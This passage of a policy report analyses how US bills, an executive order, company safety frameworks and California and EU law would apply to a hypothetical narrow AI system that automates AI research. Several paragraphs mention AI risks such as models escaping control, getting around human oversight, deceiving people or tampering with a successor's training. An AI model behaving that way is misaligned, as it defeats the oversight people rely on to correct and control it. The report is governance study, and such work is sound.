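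Keeping Version B in-house would avoid the bill's ban on deployment without compliance, since "deploy" means giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. The testing programme might still apply, because a company can become a covered developer by taking steps to start a training run, long before any release. The system must also be "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". The owner could argue that a private research tool is not, but that would be hard to maintain if the tool's discoveries went into products sold across the country.

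If the duty applied, the department could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and a company that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to report to Congress on the "automated AI development capabilities" of the systems it tested. Versions A and B both have these capabilities, but only Version B would be in the programme. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of an advanced system, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

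LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no progress since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate commerce committee on the same day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### AGI in the defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act is an annual law that sets policy for the US military. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' pursuit of AGI and draw up a policy for the department's use of advanced systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

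Section 1535 defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, a term it uses repeatedly. Congress had a definition available in Senator Mike Rounds's *S. 2604* (2025), which proposed a very similar committee with the same reporting date. That bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and "distinct from narrow artificial intelligence systems" designed for specific tasks in defined domains.

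Rounds's definition combines breadth with a comparison to humans, and does not mention autonomy or self-modification. Versions A, C and D fail it on two separate grounds, because they cannot do most cognitive tasks and their developers designed them for one domain. The exclusion of narrow systems is harder to apply to Version B, whose developer originally designed a general model. The word "potential" might also help bring Version B within the definition, if its old skills are only dormant.

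The enacted text fits the test system better, even without a definition. The committee must plan for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, "including" those that approach or achieve AGI, so its planning can cover a system that isn't close to AGI. It must also study technologies that "could enable" AGI. A machine that does AI research better than any person is an obvious example, so the committee would have good reason to study Versions A to C. Version D does not help build AGI, but it might still count as more advanced than existing systems.

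Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here because the duties fall on the Defense Department, which can choose a working definition for its own report. The same vagueness would matter much more in a law that banned AGI or made a company's licence depend on whether its system was AGI.

*FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), from the advocacy group With Honor, lists two proposed changes to the next defence act that would make further use of the term AGI. One would add progress towards AGI to the annual report on China's military. The other would make the defence department's chief digital and AI officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. Neither defines AGI, and both would again place duties on officials rather than on AI companies.

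### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar give two alternative definitions:

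- An AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so.
- An AI system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

"A broad range" is much less demanding than "most". General models on sale in late 2026 already match people at many cognitive tasks, so a strict regulator could argue that the ban covers products in everyday use. Casar presumably did not intend that, since he said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

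The looser wording, "domains *or* tasks", also gives a prosecutor some case against Version A. The prosecutor could accept that Version A works in one domain and still argue that its coding, proofs, experiments, data analysis and writing are a broad range of tasks. The same dispute arises under the EU AI Act, but the owner has a better chance of winning it here. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

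The disempowerment test does not require breadth, so a narrow system could meet it in principle. A system that only broke into computers might qualify if it could disable a country's government and armed forces. Version A could perhaps build such a system, but it could not carry out the attack because it is competent only at research. Version D might design a highly lethal poison, but someone else would have to make and use it.

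Sanders and Casar also want to ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. If any one of them is enough, as the word "or" suggests, the ban could cover all four versions. Versions A to C can probably modify themselves. Version D designs molecules better than any expert, so it could presumably help design a chemical weapon.

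Only this proposal could cover a narrow system solely because it can improve itself, but the resulting ban is very wide. Many ordinary chatbots can deceive people, and a programming assistant that edits its own settings arguably modifies its functions. A workable law would have to specify how much deception or self-modification is enough to trigger the ban.

| Proposal | Breadth | Comparison with humans | Autonomy | Self-modification | Version A |
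|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Most cognitive tasks | Potential to match or exceed | Not required | Not required | Fails |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Most domains or tasks | Match or exceed | Required | Required | Fails |
| Sanders–Casar, general ability | A broad range of domains or tasks | Match or exceed | Not required | Not required | Probably fails |
| Sanders–Casar, disempowerment | Not required | Not required | Implied by "plan and execute" | Not required | Probably fails |
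| Sanders–Casar, precursors | Not required | Not required | Not required | Apparently enough alone | Probably meets it |

The Sanders–Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it would have to be reintroduced if it did not pass by January 2027.

### The order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

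Six days after Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, President Trump applied the term to all AI. His Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. According to Roll Call, Trump had complained that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

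The executive order borrows the general statutory definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It therefore does not change which systems the law covers. The definition covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set.

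This definition does not require breadth, human-level performance or self-modification. A chess program satisfies it, because people give it the objective of winning and it decides on moves. All four versions of the test system also satisfy it. Version C counts as a whole because the definition applies to a system, and Version D recommends molecules that chemists may then make. Version A is the least clear case because it might choose its own research problems, but its owner still sets the overall objective of producing better AI.

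Under the order, therefore, both Version A and a spam filter count as "Super Intelligence". The label brings no new duties for their owners. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the term "artificial intelligence" unless somebody amends them.

Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, identifies confusion between two vocabularies as the main problem for organisations that have to comply. For example, if a federal agency asks bidders to disclose any SI they use, a drug company might answer that it has none because it takes the term to mean machines that surpass people at everything, even though its molecule-design software is covered. On December 6, 2026, Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

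The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a statutory definition of SI and possible changes to the definition of AI. Only Congress could enact these proposals. If the new definition kept the scope of the old one, narrow systems would still be covered under the new name. If it required performance above the human level in many fields and replaced "AI" throughout existing law, statutes that now cover Version D and most of the AI in use could stop applying to them.

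### The voluntary accord

Technology executives signed a separate accord at the White House on the day of the order, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The vice president described the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

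Whether an accord of this kind covers a narrow system depends on how its commitments are worded. A company-wide promise, such as one to protect all of a company's models from theft, would cover Version A if a signatory owned it, even though the model is small, narrow and used only in-house. A promise to test models trained with more than a certain amount of compute might not cover it. A promise about "Super Intelligence" would cover Version A if the term meant what it means in the order, but not if it meant machines that surpass people in nearly every field.

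A new company could build Version A without making any such promise. The accord is voluntary, so even a signatory that broke its promise would not face the daily fines in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or the prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill.

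## Capability thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company plans to take once a model has them. All three include a capability threshold for automated AI research. These thresholds depend on how much research a system can do, or on how much faster AI improves as a result, so a system can cross them even if it can't do other work, such as drafting a contract.

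### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, includes an entry on automated research. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which could by itself quickly lead to the other dangers.

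Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

- Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI progress has undergone "dramatic acceleration", for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second condition is defined more exactly. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's aggregate capabilities to improve at double the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or more chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

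Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, and because gains multiply from year to year, the yearly gain has to be squared. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double that rate, the yearly gain is 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three years of their usual progress.

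The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI only kept progress from slowing. Suppose ideas became so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, and AI tools kept it level. AI would then be doubling the rate compared with a world without it, but Anthropic wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and a steady pace might continue without accelerating.

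Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI-development activity, search those logs with AI, and test its models systematically for bad behaviour. It must also have an outside expert review its risk report if the public version leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. Anthropic promises to delay development in two narrower situations: when it has a significant lead and no strong argument that it has contained the risk, and when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

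Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report must cover any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". That description fits Version A well and applies regardless of its training compute.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls this capability "AI self-improvement" and gives it two levels. A model is at the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, as shown by either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

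OpenAI's measure of speed is harder to meet than Anthropic's because it requires a fivefold acceleration instead of a doubling. The consequence of meeting it is also heavier. OpenAI must have strong security controls at the High level, but at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only in-house, if they substantially advance what AI can do.

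OpenAI's evidence comes partly from tests of research skill. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it tested whether the model could reproduce code changes made by OpenAI engineers, replicate published papers and diagnose problems that had delayed real projects by at least a day. It concluded that GPT-5 had not reached the High level. Tests like these suit a narrow system because they cover only research skill.

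The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches either level. If a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for its safety before release or, for the more advanced research capabilities, before large-scale internal use. The framework recommends stronger protection against theft for the automation level than for the acceleration level.

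The "can automate" level would apply on the day a company switches on Version A, but the acceleration level would apply only after the model has sped up progress, which might take months to show up in new models.

### Applying the thresholds to the test system

Each framework binds only the company that wrote it, so these results suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind owns the system.

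| Version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Meets it | Critical | Meets the automation level |
| B | Meets it | Critical | Meets the automation level |
| C | Meets it | Critical | Probably meets the automation level |
| D | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Version A is better at machine-learning research than the best human researchers, so it meets OpenAI's Critical level almost by definition. It should also be cheap enough to meet Anthropic's first condition. One copy producing 100 tokens a second needs 1.4×10^13 FLOP per second, about 3.5% of a chip that sustains 4×10^14, which costs 7 cents an hour at $2 a chip-hour. Chips are usually less efficient when generating text than when training, but even at a hundred times that price, a copy would cost $7 an hour, far less than a research engineer, and the experiments would cost the same whoever designed them.

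Anthropic could argue that Version A does not meet the first condition, which requires models that could replace its "entire set" of research scientists and engineers. Some researchers at AI companies study how models affect society or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Version A could not replace them because it knows nothing about those subjects. But excluding Version A because it could not replace a few specialists in other fields would defeat the threshold's purpose, and Version A could still meet the second condition.

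That condition does involve breadth, but in the models that Version A helps to build rather than in Version A itself. Anthropic looks at aggregate capabilities, so those models have to improve broadly. If they were dramatically better at mathematics and programming but no better at anything else, the total might not double. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe could therefore meet the first condition but fail the second.

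Version B gives the same results. It is probably larger than Version A and costs more to run, but the cost limit leaves plenty of room. Anthropic's policy refers to what "our models" could do, and the plural supports including Version C, as does OpenAI's coverage of agentic systems. Google DeepMind assesses models, so it is somewhat unclear whether a group of ten counts. Excluding the group would be strange, since it can automate a research team's work as well as a single model can.

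Version D falls outside all three thresholds because it does not do AI research. Anthropic's general description mentions weapons development, but the conditions the company currently applies concern only AI. Each company also has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and Version D might cross one of those. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers AI that could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, for weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Version D could supply the design expertise but can't help make or spread the weapon, so whether it crosses this threshold depends on how much of the difficulty lies in those steps.

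### How Anthropic came to meet its own threshold

Anthropic has so far applied its threshold only to general models. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

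By August, Anthropic was close to its threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of that month's risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Models can cross the threshold while posing a low risk because it is meant as an early warning.

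In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. Leading a quarter of the work is far from replacing every researcher, so the August figure does not satisfy the first condition. The increase is useful evidence for the second condition because it suggests that automation grew quickly while progress accelerated.

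In early November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It announced in an amended filing on November 10 that it had done so. Anthropic based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allowed this because it included the words "or expect."

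This finding was about Claude, a general model, so it is not an example of a narrow system meeting the condition. But Anthropic did not give Claude's breadth as its reason, and a narrow system that created the same expectation would have met the same condition.

### METR's assessment of the acceleration

Five days before the amended filing, METR published the most detailed outside evidence on the question, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method and results. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but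 Anthropic gave it free access to Claude.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it extends to broader real-world abilities.

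The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump.

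When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". Anthropic's models were therefore still well short of Version A. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious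 bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and a list of subjects it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

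Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. The public figure alone is not quite enough to show this, because it is 1.9 rather than 2, with wide uncertainty on both sides. METR also compared recent progress with the rate over a particular nineteen months, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If progress was faster in some earlier period, the acceleration by Anthropic's definition is smaller. There is a much stronger case that the company had reason to *expect* a doubling, which is what Anthropic argued.

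### How company thresholds acquire legal force

A company's framework is ordinarily a public promise, but parts of such frameworks now have legal force. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a safety framework for its frontier models (very large models with broad training). In the framework, the developer must explain how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Each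 violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

The state thus enforces thresholds that companies set. If a company promises in its SB 53 framework to take certain precautions once a model can automate AI research, it breaks the law by ignoring that promise. But the law doesn't require companies to set a threshold for research automation. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Doubling the pace of AI research would meet this definition only if it created a risk of such an incident, such as a model tampering with its successor's training to escape control.

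Anthropic's threshold may therefore have less legal force than it appears to. The company says in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A breach of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would clearly violate the statute only if one of those frameworks contained the same commitment.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires companies to define measurable tiers of systemic risk, based at least partly on what their models can do, and to decide which tiers are acceptable. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI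 research among the capabilities to consider, and it treats models that create or improve AI on their own as one way people might lose control. It does not set a figure like Anthropic's doubling, so each company chooses the point at which automation moves a model into a higher tier.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it must show by other means that it meets the Act's mandatory safety duties.

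These laws apply their capability thresholds only to models they already cover. A large frontier developer that owned Version B would probably have to include it in its SB 53 framework and assess it under the EU's safety rules. Neither law would require this for Version C, or for Version A unless the Commission designated it. If Version A's owner also sold a much larger general model, SB 53 would require a framework for that model but not for Version A, even if Version A had designed the larger model.

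A new company that owned only Version A could set its own threshold for automated research, cross it on the first day and ignore it, or it could decline to set one.

### Companies as authors and judges of their thresholds

Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed its threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the company's public purpose.

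Anthropic has used its power to revise the policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic then reworded the research threshold in April and again in July, as its models approached it. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

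Defenders reply that the earlier commitment was never as firm as people supposed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic itself argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones might set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but in making it Anthropic concedes the critics' main point that a threshold that depends on competitors' behaviour can't guarantee any particular precaution.

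It is hard to tell whether the July revision was a clarification or a concession. It made Anthropic's threshold harder to meet by excluding cases in which AI only prevents a slowdown. The change fits the purpose Anthropic gave, and the company still declared the threshold met four months later, which is some evidence that it had not changed the threshold to avoid meeting it. However, the declaration no longer brought a commitment to pause, as it would have under the 2023 policy, and a company is more likely to admit that it has met a condition when the consequences are small.

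Anthropic's main remedy is outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company and who receive an almost complete version of the risk report. METR's criticism of the February and August reports suggests that reviewers are willing to disagree in public. But they cannot overrule the company, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. SB 53 adds a small check by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

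### Whether anyone can measure the speed-up

Thresholds based on speed need a number, and the numbers that are easiest to collect, such as the amount of code written, can mislead. Thomas Kwa, in an analysis for METR (2026), lists several ways in which a large increase in code could overstate the gain to research. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also produce code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may even write code that contributes nothing, because writing it with AI is fun. Kwa presents the analysis as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

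Surveys have a different problem, because an employee's answer may not correspond to any particular notion of speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises this objection and describes the public evidence on how much Anthropic's Mythos model accelerated research as extremely limited.

Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by much less. Cotra estimates that for total progress to double while computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which leads Cotra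 to guess that researchers at Anthropic were working about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Kwa instead guesses that overall research would go twice as fast when researchers were sped up about 3.5 times. Much of the gap between this figure and Cotra's 10 may arise because Kwa leaves growth in computing power out of the total. On Cotra's simple model, doubling algorithmic progress alone would require a speed-up of 2² = 4, which is close to his figure. Anthropic's threshold concerns total progress, so her larger estimate is more relevant to it. A company that confused the two measures could believe it had crossed the threshold when it was less than halfway there. Anthropic's April revision was partly meant to prevent this by clarifying that the threshold refers to the rate of progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

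The test system shows one advantage of a threshold that does not use speed. A new company that built Version A could not calculate an acceleration, because it would have no earlier model generations to compare with. It could still test whether Version A was able to do its researchers' jobs by giving it the same problems as the staff. OpenAI's "superhuman" agent and Google DeepMind's automation level also rely on this kind of comparison. However, the warning may come too late, because METR's estimate suggests that AI can roughly double the pace of progress while people still do the most important parts of the work.

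Redwood Research suggests that companies that keep evidence private either publish their reasoning, even informally, or let outsiders review it in confidence. METR carried out a substantial confidential review during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the complete report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A subpoena could get around redactions that protect Anthropic from its rivals, since lawmakers can examine documents without publishing them, but Congress would first have to know that there was something to request.

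## Proposals for definitions that would cover narrow systems

The companies' thresholds for automated AI research describe Versions A to C well, but they bind only the companies that adopt them. A legislature that wanted the same coverage would have to write it into a statute, where the wording must meet stricter standards than in a company policy.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six standards for legal definitions from EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because EU measures may not go further than their purpose requires. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its aim. It must be precise and understandable, since US courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess what it means. It should also be practicable, so that somebody with ordinary information can apply it with little effort, and flexible enough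 to survive technical progress. Schuett classes these last two as good legislative practice, while the other standards have a firmer legal basis.

He concludes that existing definitions of "AI" are over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and advises legislators not to use the term to set a law's scope. He recommends that they instead name the source of the risk, which may be any of three things: how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. For AGI, he expects any definition of general intelligence to be too vague, so he prefers naming abilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

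This wording removes the breadth test but fits the test system badly. A chess program that learns by playing against itself qualifies because it repeatedly improves its own performance. Version A might not qualify, because it designs better successors while its own weights stay the same.

Schuett acknowledges that an ability alone is a crude test. Vending machines and industrial robots can both move physical objects but carry very different risks. He recommends combining several elements. Each condition a drafter adds with "and" excludes some harmless systems, but it also gives the owner of a dangerous one another way to avoid the definition.

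### Naming the dangerous function

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track trends in AI systems' ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI. This wording contains no breadth test, compute figure or comparison with humans, and Versions A to C easily meet it.

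The bill would do less about Version A than this suggests, because its testing provisions apply only to systems that NIST's director deems "frontier", and only when the developer agrees to an evaluation before release. The office of Rep. Harrigan, one of the bill's two sponsors, stresses that participation would remain voluntary. A start-up that kept Version A in-house could decline to take part.

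However, the bill might expose Version A through its successors. A developer that submitted a frontier model for testing would have to disclose, if asked, how much of the research behind it an AI system had done, and estimate how much of that work was done without human review. If Version A had designed the model, the disclosure would reveal that the company had an automated researcher.

Support for monitoring this function is fairly broad. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the other sponsor's announcement, presents the bill as a response to a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI also proposed tracking progress towards recursive self-improvement in its June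 2026 blueprint for federal law.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of that blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. She argues that a duty to monitor it cannot bind anyone until one exists. Under the House bill, developers would report whatever figures they already keep and explain how they made their estimates, which partly avoids this problem. That is enough for gathering information, but a ban or a licence would need a more precise threshold.

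Representative Ro Khanna is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. Version A's owner could again object that the model improves only its successors. The outcome would depend on the bill's definition, which Khanna had not published when he described the plan.

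A rule can also restrict the research itself, whoever or whatever does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would stop research likely to lead to superintelligence, while expressly allowing safe AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. Such a rule would cover Version A's work however narrow the system is, because that work is the restricted research. Enforcement would be harder, because the draft relies on the small number of people with the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands at most. Inspectors could interview them, and they might report violations. A company that used copies of Version A instead would have few researchers to interview.

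The main weakness of naming functions is that the list will be incomplete. A law about automated AI research misses Version D, and one that adds chemical weapons will still miss whatever its drafters did not foresee. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that regulators who concentrate on an unimportant route to danger could overlook the important ones. The Center for Data Innovation suggests that Congress have a federal testing centre develop a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. That would keep the list current, but it would make it harder for developers to predict which rules would apply to their next model.

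### Defining AI by its effects

A law can also regulate a harm without defining the technology that causes it. Nicholas Garcia argues for this approach in the closing chapter of *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI. He argues that discrimination, unsafe products and deception all predate AI, and that a law aimed at a harm often lasts longer than one aimed at a tool. US telecommunications law shows the danger of writing a law around a particular technology. Its drafters had voice calls over dedicated circuits in mind, and regulators later struggled to classify networks that send data in packets.

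An effect-based law would treat all four versions alike. If one of Version D's molecules poisoned people, or a model designed by Version A shut down a hospital, the victims would not need to prove that the system was general, large or even an AI model. "Transformative AI" is also an effect-based term, which is why it can include a narrow research system.

A law triggered by a system's effects applies late, because the effects take time to appear. Suppose a company starts using Version A in 2027 and has it design a new model. The company releases that model in 2028, and it causes a disaster in 2029. A law triggered by the disaster would apply two years after the most important decision, which was to start using Version A. That delay can be tolerable for ordinary accidents, because the company can pay compensation and change its methods, but it is much less tolerable for a change in who holds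 power, because no court could reverse it.

Drafters can make the law apply earlier by covering systems that *could* have the effect, as Sanders and Casar do with systems able to disempower humanity. But until the effect occurs, a regulator can judge whether a system could cause it only from what the system can do. The law therefore still needs a test of dangerous functions, and the effect mainly explains why those functions matter.

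### Regulating the developer

Most legal definitions describe the technology. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sorts definitions of general-purpose AI by five criteria for what a law covers, none of which depends on the size of the company: a written description, a numerical threshold such as compute, the context of use, formal designation by an authority, and the type of output.

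Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law regulate large AI developers as companies. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Some dangers, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems, are not properties of a model.

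Two of their arguments are especially relevant to the test system. They doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train, which is the difficulty with Version C. They also imagine a developer using a regulated model to discover a new design, then training a second model on that design with less compute than the threshold. A law about models would need a rule for whether the second model is also regulated, while a law about developers covers both because the same company owns them.

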